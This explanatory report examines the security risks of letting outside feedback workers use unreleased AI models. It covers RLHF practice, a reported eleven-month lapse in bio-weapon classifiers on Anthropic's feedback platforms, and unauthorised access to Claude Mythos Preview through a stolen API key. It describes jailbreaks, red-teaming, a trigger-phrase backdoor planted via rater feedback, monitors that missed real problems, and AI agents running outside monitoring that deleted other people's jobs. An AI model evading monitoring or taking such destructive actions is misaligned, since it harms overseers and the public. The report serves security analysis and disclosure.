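# Security risks of giving outside feedback workers access to AI models before release

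## How outside workers come to use unfinished models

Companies that develop large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, pay people outside the company to help train and test the models. These feedback workers, also called crowdworkers, contractors or data labelers, talk to a model, compare its answers, write better ones, or try to make it produce something harmful. Many find the work through a vendor, a company such as Scale AI or Mercor that recruits and manages them for developers. They reach the model through a feedback platform, software that shows them its answers and collects their judgements.

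Outside workers give some of their feedback before the model is released, which creates a security problem. They can use the model in ways its developer never intended or pass on what it wrote. Because their feedback shapes the model, they can also deliberately make it worse.

An unreleased model may be fully trained, or it may be a checkpoint, which is a copy of the model's weights (the numbers it has learned) that the developer saved partway through training, possibly before any safety training. Most public incidents involve finished models that the developer had held back or restricted. The best evidence of outsiders using partly trained models is in research papers from 2022 and 2023.

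### The training sequence

In the first stage, pretraining, the developer trains a neural network to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection, much of it from the web. The result, called a base model, continues whatever text it receives. If given a question, it may answer it or produce more questions, since lists of questions are common on web pages. Feedback workers normally have no part in pretraining.

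Outside workers enter at the next stage, supervised fine-tuning, in which people write examples of good answers and the developer trains the base model to imitate them. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, with about 13,000 prompts. For the first version, workers also had to write the prompts, because customers seldom sent instructions to the base model, GPT-3. Workers can write such examples without access to a model.

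The outsider meets the unfinished model when comparisons begin. The fine-tuned model writes several answers to one prompt, and a worker ranks them. OpenAI's comparison data covered some 33,000 prompts. On data of this kind the developer trains a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a single score, as a prediction of how much people would like it. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the corresponding paper from Anthropic, gave the relation between scores and preferences. If answers A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

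P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

so a lead of one point means that about 73% of choices should go to A, and a lead of two points about 88%.

Reinforcement learning comes last. The model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the weights towards answers that score well. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the score for drifting too far from the starting model. In 2022, Anthropic used a penalty so small that Bai and colleagues thought it might be unnecessary. Workers take no part in this step, but their earlier choices affect the model through the score. The whole procedure, from the comparisons onward, is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

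Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that, in practice, developers repeat the cycle of collecting feedback and training on it, even though a diagram of the process may show only one early round of feedback. Workers therefore return to a model that is partway through its reinforcement learning.

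### Why workers get the current checkpoint

A reward model learns from answers that an earlier version of the language model wrote. Reinforcement learning then pushes the language model towards kinds of answers that were rare or absent in the reward model's training data, where its scores are least reliable. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey of the method, says this weakness mainly affects good answers, because the initial model wrote mostly mediocre ones and the reward model had few good ones to learn from.

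Bai and colleagues measured the effect by splitting their comparisons into two halves and training a separate reward model on each. They then trained a language model against one reward model and used the other only as a check. The two scores agreed at first, but after about 150,000 training samples, the reward model used for training gave consistently higher scores than the other. By then the language model was partly learning to exploit errors in the reward model used to train it.

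To address this, Anthropic repeated the process about once a week for roughly five weeks. Each time, it gave crowdworkers its best model, added their new comparisons to the old ones, and trained a new reward model and a new language model. This phase produced 22,000 comparisons. Because reinforcement learning also tends to narrow the range of answers a model gives, Anthropic made the data more varied by offering several snapshots at once, taken from different weeks and from different points within a training run. People hired through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and the freelance site Upwork were therefore chatting with models that were still partway through training.

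Bai and colleagues tested whether the fresh data caused the improvement by running two trainings with identical settings and about 44,000 comparisons each. One used only comparisons from the start of the project. The other drew a third of its comparisons from that period, a third from the weekly models, and a third from an intermediate method in which a reward model picks the best of several (usually 16) candidate answers. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the model trained on the mixed data. Because the mix included both newer kinds of data, the experiment does not show how much the weekly refresh contributed, but it does rule out the amount of data as the explanation.

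Meta worked in much the same way. *Llama 2* (2023), its paper on the model family of that name, reports collecting over a million preference comparisons in 14 weekly batches, using better versions of the chat model as they became available. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) treats the weekly schedule at Anthropic and Meta as typical of the practice. A few months later, Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) noted in *RLHF Workflow* that researchers widely found the iterated method much better than a single round. Because groups with small budgets usually cannot afford a standing workforce, they replaced human raters with an automated judge, built from public preference datasets, that rated each new model's answers. This method allows training on current answers without showing them to outsiders, although the judge's ratings still depend on data that others collected.

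Companies have disclosed much less about 2025 and 2026. Anthropic repeats a passage in the system cards that accompany its models, stating that it engages workers through data work platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". The passage appeared in the 2025 card for Claude 4 and, according to ConductAtlas, a site that records clauses from company documents, in the 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.8. Preference selection means choosing between answers, so outside workers evidently still do this. The passage does not specify which version of the model they are choosing for or how far along its training is. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, part of a project that scores AI developers on disclosure, gave the company no credit on this subject. Anthropic had told the graders that it used internal teams and a variety of outside vendors and that further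 details were proprietary. The graders also declined to count the worker instructions in Anthropic's older research because they could not tell whether anyone still used them.

Some of the OpenAI work that has become public concerns a released product. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, described a project in which hundreds of contractors read real ChatGPT conversations and rated the responses. Developers still have a statistical reason to test current checkpoints, and it would be surprising if the large ones had all stopped. But the weekly exposure of half-trained models is documented only for the earlier period.

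### What a checkpoint may lack

A model learns to refuse dangerous requests by training on data about them. Until the developer adds that data, the model will try to help with anything. Bai and colleagues trained some models purely on helpfulness and others on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness, and found the purely helpful ones far easier to provoke into harmful output. They also put models trained on different mixtures of the two onto the feedback platform, so a worker in 2022 could not assume that the model they were using had been fully trained to refuse dangerous requests.

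A blocking classifier is a different kind of protection: a separate model that watches the conversation and stops it when dangerous content appears. It is part of the service around the model, not the weights, so saving a checkpoint does not save the classifier. Someone has to connect one to each platform that runs the model. Outside workers can therefore receive a fully trained model that still refuses dangerous requests but has no classifier, or a raw checkpoint behind a very good classifier.

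Developers also remove protections on purpose. In its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic described testing "helpful-only" snapshots, from which it had removed safeguards and harmlessness training, alongside snapshots with the usual safety training. The tests were meant to track how capabilities relevant to catastrophic risks developed during training. Refusals would have made those capabilities harder to measure, because a model that declines to explain how to culture a pathogen may or may not know how. The card describes these snapshots as material for evaluations, and that description does not mention giving ordinary feedback workers access to them.

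Red-teamers, the workers whose job is to provoke harmful output, need permissive models for similar reasons. If a classifier blocks an attack, the red-teamer doesn't learn how the model would have responded. Developers may also use the attacks as training data, in which case they need a record of the harmful answers. In Anthropic's 2022 set-up, the red-teamer saw two replies at each turn and continued the conversation from the more harmful one. Bai and colleagues chose this design so that workers could fully trick and exploit the model. They later regretted that the data contained many examples of what to avoid but hardly any of a thoughtful response to a bad request, and early models began recommending therapy to anyone who expressed displeasure.

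Giving red-teamers the most permissive model complicates security. Their job is to extract dangerous material, so a transcript of a red-teamer doing it well looks much like a transcript of someone stealing that material.

### The workforce

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, choosing them by a screening test. *Structured Like a Language Model* (2022), a critical essay on the system, notes that they came through Upwork and Scale AI, and that OpenAI's researchers trained them, wrote them detailed instructions and stayed in close contact throughout. At Anthropic, roughly 20 people produced about 80% of the early data. Anthropic's researchers judged workers by reading samples of their conversations, invited the good ones to a Slack channel, and corresponded with them by email. They did not filter workers by how often they agreed with the researchers' own choices, and later found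 that the agreement was only about 63%.

Today's workforce is too large to manage through one Slack channel. According to an internal document Cox obtained, OpenAI projects can include more than ten thousand contractors. Mercor says about 30,000 professionals work through it each week, according to 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese article whose title means "Their new job is teaching AI to replace them". The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that about 50,000 people had access to Anthropic's feedback platforms over eleven months. These figures can't be added together because they count different things (one company's projects, one vendor's week, and everyone who had access over eleven months), and not everyone counted can talk to an unreleased model. Still, compared with 40 people on one project, the workforce has grown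 by two to three orders of magnitude.

The kind of worker has also changed, partly because judging has become harder. In Meta's data, the share of comparisons in which workers found the two answers about equally good rose sharply as the model improved. Anthropic's reward model correctly predicted 74% of held-out choices for the earliest answers and 67% for the latest. When both answers are fluent and plausible, it may take a lawyer or a physician to judge which is better.

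According to an article on 凤凰网, AI companies now buy expertise because software can automatically check whether a program runs, but not whether a financial analysis or a piece of advertising copy is good. They have spent billions of dollars having professionals write detailed standards for what counts as good work. One worker, identified by the pseudonym Katya, joined several hundred people on a Mercor project who invented questions that users might ask, wrote ideal answers, and listed the criteria that made them ideal. Each task took hours. Her next project was of the older type, grading conversations that a chatbot had already held with real users.

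Pay varies enormously. The top of the range is $400 an hour, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). On 4 December 2026, AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, which tracks public job boards, found a median advertised rate of $300 an hour at Surge AI and $24 at another vendor, Volga Partners, for the same category of work in law, medicine and finance. Many people earn less than the advertised rates. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a survey of 160 US data workers by the union Communications Workers of America, found a median of $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year. Two thirds spent at least three hours a week at the computer waiting for tasks, mostly without pay, and 87% said they regularly got tasks for which nobody had adequately trained them. The union has an interest in such findings and the sample is small, but the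 gap between $15 and $400 is too wide for sampling to explain and reflects two separate labour markets. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) says the better-paid group is a mixture of laid-off corporate professionals, underemployed writers, people with full-time jobs earning extra in the evenings, and recent holders of advanced degrees who cannot find other work.

Even the better-paid work is precarious. Katya signed a contract, accepted a background check and installed monitoring software on her computer. Two days after she started, the project stopped, and some days later a manager said it was over. The next offer gave her 45 minutes between signing the contract and the induction call, on a Sunday evening. Nobody told her whose model she was training; managers spoke only of "the client". In 2022 the researchers who built the model knew many of their raters individually. Now a developer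 may know little about its workers, who may not know which company's model they are training, and the vendor between them often does whatever vetting takes place.

### Levels of access and kinds of loss

How much damage a worker could do depends first on which of roughly four levels of access the platform allows. The third level is an API key, a secret string that lets software use a model over the network.

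| Access | What the holder can do | What the developer still controls |
|---|---|---|
| Rating fixed answers | Read and judge text that the model produced earlier | The prompts, the choice of model, and everything on the screen |
| Open conversation | Ask anything and steer the exchange over many turns | The interface, which can log and block messages and limit their number |
| API key | Send requests from any program, at machine speed, outside the assigned task | The servers, and so the power to log requests or cancel the key |
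| Weights | Run the model in private, retrain it, remove its refusals | Nothing |

Comparing answers requires only the lowest level of access. A developer can generate the current checkpoint's answers in-house and send workers only the text, which would meet the statistical need for fresh data. Anthropic chose live conversation in 2022 because dialogue comes naturally to people and covers almost any task that involves text. The Next Web reported that most workers on Anthropic's platforms could still converse freely in 2026. Red-teaming is harder to do with text alone, because an attacker has to react to what the model does. Casper and colleagues note that API access is enough for many automated attacks, but that having the weights enables stronger ones.

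In the simplest kind of loss, someone uses the model to get help that the developer meant to withhold, such as instructions for a weapon or a working cyberattack. This requires at least open-ended conversation with the model. The person can't get more help once their access ends, but they keep whatever the model has already written.

Copying a model is a more lasting risk. In distillation, someone collects a large number of a model's answers and trains another model on them, which gains some of the same abilities. One person typing collects answers slowly, so an API key or a large group of workers pooling what they see is much better suited to the purpose. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) lists distillation among seven areas of harm, alongside cyber operations and biological misuse. The only misuse in that report to involve the company's most capable classes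 of model, Fable and Mythos, was a case of illicit distillation.

A thief who takes a model's weights has the model itself and doesn't need to imitate it. Feedback work never requires giving workers the weights, so a worker would have to break in or find a fault in the platform to get them. The developer's methods are far easier to take. Workers must read a project's instructions, prompts and grading criteria to do their jobs, and these show what the developer is trying to teach and how it defines success. Katya and her colleagues wrote part of this material themselves. Someone with no access to any model could take the material to a competitor.

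Workers with only the lowest level of access can also corrupt training, because the model is trained on their judgements. Cox spoke to a contractor, with experience at several AI companies, who sometimes picked the worst answer on purpose and sometimes picked at random. The contractor doubted that this made much difference, since hundreds of others were rating the same material. Workers who can converse freely with the model have more ways to sabotage it. Casper and colleagues describe a worker who rewards harmful behaviour whenever a chosen phrase appears, which teaches the model to misbehave when it sees that phrase, although in 2023 they considered it unclear how feasible this was. One worker's influence depends greatly on how the work is divided. In 2022, Anthropic's 20 most prolific crowdworkers each contributed about 4% of the data on average.

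## Anthropic's feedback platforms without biological-weapons filters, 2025–2026

For about eleven months, outside feedback workers used Anthropic's models without the classifiers meant to block help with building biological weapons. Anthropic disclosed this on 14 August 2026 in its August *Risk Report* (2026), the second in a series estimating how much catastrophic risk its models pose. A setting on Anthropic's side had removed the classifiers for all of the workers, who were using the platforms as Anthropic intended.

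Indirect evidence suggests that some of the models were finished and others were not. The concern applies only to models capable enough to need the classifiers.

### What the classifiers do

Anthropic's blocking classifiers are language models that check both what the user types and what the main model writes. The company trains them using a "constitution" that describes which content to block and which to allow. When Anthropic later loosened the biology classifier on a public model, Fable 5, staff revised the constitution with advice from experts, wrote new training data based on it, and retrained the classifier.

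Anthropic introduced the classifiers in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4. In one test described in its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), staff disguised 25 harmful biology questions using known tricks for getting past safeguards, which produced about 10,000 test cases. The classifiers blocked 99.7% of them.

A public contest gave a better idea of how much work it takes to beat such a system. Contestants attacked an earlier version, which Anthropic had trained to block questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past it on the first of eight questions, only four got answers to all eight. Each of those four worked for at least an estimated 33 hours, and the average was 50. Their answers were usually less detailed than an unprotected model's. The classifiers Anthropic deployed were smaller and tuned to raise fewer false alarms, so they may have been easier to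 beat.

With the classifiers off, the only remaining barrier is the model's own training to refuse, which Anthropic considered weak. In the same 2025 report, the company wrote that people could easily find "universal jailbreaks" for most AI models on the internet. A universal jailbreak is a way of phrasing requests that gets a model to answer most questions in a forbidden subject.

Anthropic had also tested how much a model without safeguards could help people plan to acquire a biological weapon. According to its February *Risk Report* (2026), participants had two days to draft a plan, which the consultancy Deloitte then graded. Those with internet access but no Claude scored 25%, while those using Claude Opus 4 with its safeguards removed scored 63%. The second score was about 2.5 times the first, below Anthropic's threshold of 2.8, and every participant still made critical errors. Anthropic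 adopted the stricter protections anyway because it could no longer rule out the need for them. It did not repeat the trial on Opus 4.6, its most capable model when it published the report, and it acknowledged that it is hard to infer from such scores how much a model would help with a real project lasting months.

The February report divides would-be attackers by their resources. Its chapter "CB weapons threat model 1" (CB stands for chemical and biological) covers individuals or small groups with limited means who want a known weapon. Another chapter covers better-resourced teams, perhaps with expert backing, who want to create a new weapon that could do far more damage than COVID-19. The phrase "CB-1 threat actors", which Anthropic used in August, evidently refers to the attackers in the first chapter. A model's help could matter a great deal to this less capable group because it might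 raise a novice to the level of an expert.

### How the protection came off

The fault came from a flag, a software setting that Anthropic used internally to turn off blocking for a piece of traffic. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) that traffic from the vendors' workers carried this flag, so it passed through as if it came from Anthropic's own staff. This lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first released a model with the classifiers, until April 2026.

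The flag also turned off logging of what the classifiers would have caught. According to the August report, as quoted by The Next Web, suspicious traffic "was not recorded or propagated to any review mechanisms".

The fault probably lasted so long because the flag turned off both the blocking and the logging. If it had turned off only the blocking, the classifiers would have kept producing alerts. Red-teamers were asking dangerous questions as part of their jobs, so someone reading the alerts would have had a good chance of noticing that the answers were getting through. With the logging off too, the failure looked the same as eleven months in which nobody asked anything dangerous.

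Anthropic had planned other ways of catching such a fault. Its 2025 safeguards report described offline monitoring, in which classifiers more powerful than the real-time ones review conversations afterwards. By February 2026 the company had "de-emphasized" this because it had not found the results actionable enough. In the 2025 report, Anthropic also promised to keep testing whether the safeguards worked consistently across product surfaces (the various ways people reach a model). Typing one forbidden question into a feedback platform would probably have exposed the problem. But the February report, Anthropic admitted in August, "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface".

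The 2025 report also gives a standard for judging the lapse. Anthropic expected effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available on at most one day in every five to ten. It would regard a classifier outage in which the model answered harmful queries as similar to a universal jailbreak being available, "although worse", and it expected such outages to be rare. This was the situation on the feedback platforms every day for eleven months, although only for people with access to them.

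### Who had access, and how much they used it

The roughly 50,000 people with this access had around 133 million exchanges with the models. The vendors, rather than Anthropic, vetted these workers. Anthropic conceded that many of the vendors "did not have screening processes capable of stopping even CB-1 threat actors". All but a small minority of the workers could converse freely with the models rather than only rate a fixed set of answers.

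Anthropic's February report listed the exemptions it knew about, which let some customers use the models without classifiers. A large life sciences company could have up to 10,000 exempt users, and a few hundred other people had exemptions. A separate government product was open only to people with US security clearances. Anthropic vetted exempt customers manually, and in November 2025 it tightened the rules so that large organisations got exemptions only for individual employees who could show they needed one. Throughout this time, five times as many people as the life sciences company's maximum were working without classifiers on the feedback platforms, and none of them had gone through this process.

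Anthropic also ran a bounty programme that paid outsiders to attack the classifiers. More than 100 hackers a month took part, and the programme offered up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak. The feedback workers did not need such a jailbreak to get past the classifiers, though they might still have needed one to overcome the model's refusals.

Dividing the exchanges by the people gives an average of

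133,000,000 / 50,000 = 2,660 exchanges per person.

The 2,660 exchanges would seem like light use, about eight a day, if spread evenly over eleven months, but few people in this line of work stay on one project that long. Someone who made them all in four weeks of full-time work would have averaged 133 each working day.

The work was probably not shared evenly either, since a small group produced most of the data in Anthropic's early feedback project. Suppose, for illustration, that a fifth of the 50,000 workers produced four fifths of the exchanges. Then 10,000 people would have made 10,640 exchanges each, and the other 40,000 would have made 665 each. The average would still be 2,660, though almost no one would have made close to that many. The average also combines red-teamers with people comparing two versions of a cover letter. The most important figure for security is how many exchanges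 one determined person could have made without attracting attention, which an average doesn't show.

Anthropic's 2025 analysis assumed that an amateur would need "dozens of queries over extended periods of time" to make progress towards a weapon. Fifty queries would be less than 2% of an average worker's total, so a worker could have fitted them in among ordinary tasks.

### Which models the workers were using

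Neither The Next Web nor Mowshowitz names the exposed models or says whether they were finished. Since releasing Opus 4, Anthropic has required classifiers for every model of similar or greater general ability. In February 2026, these included the finished models Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Less capable models, such as Haiku 4.5, did not require classifiers. If some of the 133 million exchanges were with those less capable models, those exchanges were not missing any protection that Anthropic thought necessary.

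Workers probably also used some of the more capable models before release, since developers want feedback on a model's current answers. Four of the models on Anthropic's February list came out while the classifiers were off, and outsiders probably contributed to at least one of them before its release. This is an inference from how companies train models, and it does not show how many workers saw an unfinished checkpoint or how unfinished it was.

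The eleven months begin with the first public release of a model that had classifiers, so they also exclude any feedback work on Opus 4 before that release, when workers would have been talking to earlier versions of the model.

One restricted model, Claude Mythos Preview, was definitely accessible to vendors' workers without biological classifiers. A few contractors could use it for about two weeks with a stolen API key. They were acting outside their assigned work, so the incident does not show that Anthropic was giving ordinary feedback workers the same model.

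How much the missing filters mattered depends on how many workers had finished models and how many, if any, had checkpoints without safety training. Finished models still refuse most direct requests for help with a weapon, though this is a weaker barrier than the filters. Any workers who had the untrained checkpoints faced no technical barrier.

### The search through old conversations

Anthropic had not kept the classifiers' alerts, but it still had transcripts. It prompted Claude Sonnet 5, a later model, to check every message people had sent during the affected period and flag harmful biological content. Sonnet 5 marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same infrastructure. Of the other 440, 378 came from deliberate red-teaming and 62 did not.

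| Origin of the flagged transcripts | Flagged | Read by staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams | 757 | None reported |
| Red-teaming exercises | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Everything else | 62 | 62 |
| Total | 1,197 | 92 |

The staff who read the 92 transcripts found no clearly concerning misuse, but they found what Anthropic called a handful of potentially dual-use conversations, whose information could help with either legitimate research or a weapon.

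The search is good evidence that large numbers of ordinary workers were not openly asking for help with weapons, because Sonnet 5 went through all the messages and people read every flagged conversation that lacked an innocent explanation. The search is much weaker evidence that there was no careful attacker.

In a footnote, Anthropic wrote that before April 2026 a threat actor could probably have got a job at one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. A competent attacker was more likely to be in red-teaming than in other work, because a red-teamer's dangerous questions look like part of the job. Yet staff read only 30 of the 378 flagged transcripts from red-teaming (8%), while they read every flagged transcript from other work.

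The sample size is not very reassuring either. If one of the 378 transcripts had been real misuse, a random sample of 30 would have missed it 92% of the time. If ten had been, the sample would have missed them all about 43% of the time. The chance of missing every case would have fallen to 5% only if there were about 34. These figures hold only if a reader could recognise misuse on sight, but to tell a dishonest red-teamer from an honest one, someone would have to check who the worker was, what the assignment had been, and whether the questions went beyond it. Reading the remaining 348 transcripts would not have taken a company of Anthropic's size long, and it is hard to see why it stopped at 30.

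The automated stage could also have missed harmful conversations. Sonnet 5 was a general model working from a prompt, whereas the ordinary classifiers are trained for this one task. They also check both sides of a conversation, while Sonnet 5, by The Next Web's description, checked what the humans typed. Many jailbreaks make a request look harmless, so the danger is visible only in the answer. The reported results do not include an estimate of how many harmful conversations Sonnet 5 would fail to flag, which Anthropic could have measured by planting known examples among the transcripts. The company's experience with a different system suggests that this kind of screening can miss a lot. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's monitoring of its own AI agents has a second stage to remove false alarms, and that on two kinds of test this stage also removed most of the real problems.

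A patient attacker could also have divided a project into questions that each looked innocent. Anthropic makes this point elsewhere in the August report. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog, describes the company's plan to keep customers' data from its most capable models for 30 days, because neither a cyberattack campaign nor the development of a biological weapon necessarily involves any single request that looks harmful. The pattern appears only across many requests. A search that flags individual transcripts is badly suited to finding such a pattern. Anthropic would have had to judge each worker's conversations together, and the accounts of the review do not mention this step.

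### How strong the case for "no harm" is

Anthropic concluded that the lack of filters was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk. Apart from the search, its main argument was that most of the conversations were short, while building a weapon would take weeks of sustained help.

The length of a conversation is a poor measure of how much help someone received. A worker who opens a new conversation for each task can talk to a model for months without having a long one. If conversations averaged a plausible five exchanges, the average worker would have had 532 of them. Feedback work provides the kind of repeated access that Anthropic's own analysis treats as dangerous. Judging how much help a worker received requires evidence about how long each person had access and what they asked over that time.

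It is also unclear whether an attacker needs sustained help. In 2025 Anthropic acknowledged that someone might use a model to draw up a good plan quickly, then carry it out over months without further help. It thought longer advice was far more likely to be useful but said it could not be confident, and it "provisionally" left the shorter route out of its main analysis. Its own trial gave participants only two days, and their scores more than doubled. This shows that a model can improve a plan considerably in much less than several weeks, but not that two days with a model is enough to build anything, because the trial tested planning on paper and all the participants made critical errors.

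Mowshowitz similarly objected that someone trying to make a weapon may be stuck on only one or a few specific problems, so a single good answer could help them a lot, even if it would not help a beginner who was stuck on everything. Anthropic had also argued that the models' poor strategic judgment limits what anyone can get from one interaction. Mowshowitz replied that the person might need a tactical detail or a specific fact, which does not require strategic judgment.

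There are better reasons to expect that no harm followed, and they do not depend on the conversations having been short. Very few people want to cause a pandemic. One of them would have had to get hired by the right vendor, get onto a suitable project, and discover that the classifiers were off, which Anthropic did not know. The same person could have tried public jailbreaks on another company's model without applying for a job. Success would still have required materials, laboratory skill and a lot of luck.

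At least some people are interested in biological misuse, however. Anthropic included it among the activities it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, a period that overlaps with the last months of the gap. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons development* (2026) reported that the company had blocked scientists who were using Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". These reports do not connect the scientists to the feedback platforms, but the cases weaken the argument that such people are rare.

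Anthropic is probably right that nothing terrible came of this. Confidence in that conclusion should rest mostly on how rare and difficult biological attacks are, and much less on the search or the length of the conversations. The outcome is therefore weak evidence of the quality of the safeguards, because an attack would be unlikely in any given eleven months even if every company left its classifiers off.

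### The corrected rating

In February 2026, while the classifiers were still off, Anthropic rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". In August it retroactively raised that rating to low. Its current rating for biological risk, according to Mowshowitz's summary, is also low but not negligible, even though the gap has been closed since April.

The size of this change is hard to judge. Mowshowitz pointed out that the categories have no strict definitions, and Anthropic itself had written in 2025 that nobody could yet quantify this kind of risk with confidence. The correction does show that the February assessment was factually wrong, because its count of people who could use the models without classifiers left out the largest group that Anthropic had not vetted itself.

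One reason to keep a higher rating after the repair is that the discovery implies, as Anthropic wrote, an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". Mowshowitz thought this was the right thing to worry about, and he was bothered by how long such mistakes last and how many people they affect before anybody notices. If someone claimed to have beaten the classifiers, he would now think it quite likely that they had found a route where the classifiers weren't running.

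Anthropic has disclosed similar failures that did not involve feedback workers. In each, a protection was missing for some time without setting off any alarm, and the gap was discovered through something unrelated to the protection. Filters meant to keep certain transcripts out of Anthropic's training data were misconfigured, and nobody noticed for several generations of models. In one set of evaluations, models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times, which Anthropic found out only when events at OpenAI led it to review its own records. In another case, an employee's AI agents were running outside the monitoring system, on computers with very sensitive resources, and staff discovered them because one had deleted many other people's jobs.

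The known repairs are fairly basic: traffic through the feedback platforms stopped bypassing the classifiers in April 2026, and Anthropic searched the old transcripts. The footnote about hiring also refers to the time "before April 2026", which suggests that vetting or access at the vendors changed then too, although The Next Web gives no details. In the same month, an outside tip alerted Anthropic to the stolen API key on the same platforms. It is unclear whether the investigation of the key uncovered the missing classifiers. If it did, the company's routine checks had found neither problem.

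The security blog was blunter about the gap than Anthropic. It said that a safety-critical control that failed for eleven months and stopped its own logging was "not a minor incident regardless of outcome". Most news coverage had led with the change in the rating for misalignment (the risk that a model itself acts against its developer's intentions), but The Next Web considered the gap more serious. Mowshowitz criticized the mistake but was grateful for the disclosure, since Anthropic could have kept quiet about much of what it revealed.

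No outside body is known to have checked Anthropic's account of the gap, including its figures for the feedback platforms and its judgment that reading 92 transcripts was enough. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, can request an external review of these reports but had not done so. The evaluation group METR reviewed different parts of the February and August reports. METR (2026) examined the February chapter on AI that automates research. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined the August chapter on misalignment, using only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic also had one of its own models, Mythos 5, review its work. That review took 24 minutes, and Anthropic printed the results in the misalignment chapter.

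Anthropic said it disclosed these failures partly so that other developers would look for the same gaps. According to The Next Web, no competitor had published anything comparable about its own safeguards. Other developers also use many outside workers, and they may have published nothing comparable because they checked and found no gaps or because they have not looked.

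## Unauthorised use of Claude Mythos Preview through a vendor, April 2026

In April 2026, people with access through one of Anthropic's vendors used Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous to release to the public. They had no permission to use it, unlike the workers on the unfiltered platforms, who were doing jobs Anthropic gave them. Bloomberg published one account on 21 April, relying on an anonymous source connected with a private online forum. Anthropic gave another in its August Risk Report, which describes a few contractors who got hold of an API key. The two accounts may describe the same event, but this is unconfirmed.

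### The model and its restrictions

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April. The company had said the model could code well enough to "surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities", according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026). Anthropic had used the model to find a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (2026). Mozilla had used it to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser.

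Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, under a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix vulnerabilities in their own systems before attackers had a similar model. The partners included Apple, Amazon, Cisco, Google, JPMorgan Chase, Microsoft and Nvidia, along with about 40 other organisations. The US National Security Agency also had access. Tech Brew (2026) noted that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which protects critical infrastructure in the US, did not.

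Mythos Preview appears to have been a finished model, since Anthropic had assessed its risks and was supplying it to partners for real work. Anthropic planned to release other models of the same class eventually, but not this one. On 9 June, according to Nolan (2026), it released Fable 5 to everyone and Mythos 5 to vetted partners. The two have identical weights, but Fable 5's blocking classifiers cover more subjects. The public was therefore not supposed to have any model of this class for the nine weeks between the April announcement and Fable 5's release.

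### Bloomberg's account

According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), a handful of people in a private Discord channel gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. The channel was for people who hunt for information about unreleased models. They used bots, among other methods, to search GitHub and other sites for details that Anthropic and others had left exposed.

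The longer extracts in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* describe how the group got in. One of them had done contract work evaluating Anthropic's models, so already had permission to use some models and the software for evaluating them. The group guessed where Mythos Preview was online from the format Anthropic had used for other models. They knew that format from an earlier data breach at the vendor Mercor.

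Fortune (2026) reported the Mercor breach on 2 April, five days before Anthropic announced the model. Anthropic may not have known by then what the stolen files contained. But it could have known that outsiders might have details it had shared with a vendor, and it could have given the new model a location that didn't follow the old format.

Bloomberg's source said that the group wanted to play with new models, not cause damage. The group had been using Mythos Preview regularly for tasks like building simple websites, but had not given it any prompts about cybersecurity. The source also claimed that the group could use "a slew of other unreleased Anthropic AI models". This is the only suggestion in either account that the outsiders reached unfinished models. The extracts do not name these models or show how far along their training was.

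The group backed up its story with screenshots and a live demonstration. The demonstration is good evidence that the group could use the model, but it shows little about what the group had done with it over the previous two weeks. The source had an obvious interest in making the group sound harmless. The group had also chosen simple tasks partly to avoid detection by Anthropic, so that choice is weak evidence of good intentions. Gizmodo called Bloomberg's story "very cagily-written", and outsiders can't check much of it because Bloomberg withheld the identities of the source and the contractor's employer.

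### Anthropic's account

In April, Anthropic said only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". It had no indication that the activity had gone beyond the vendor or affected its own systems.

The August Risk Report gave more detail. After an outside tip in April, according to The Next Web, Anthropic found that a handful of workers at data-labelling vendors had used a flaw in a feedback platform to get an API key, which they then used to reach models outside their assigned work. This route was open for several weeks, and Mythos Preview was available through it for about two of them. Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the route the same day.

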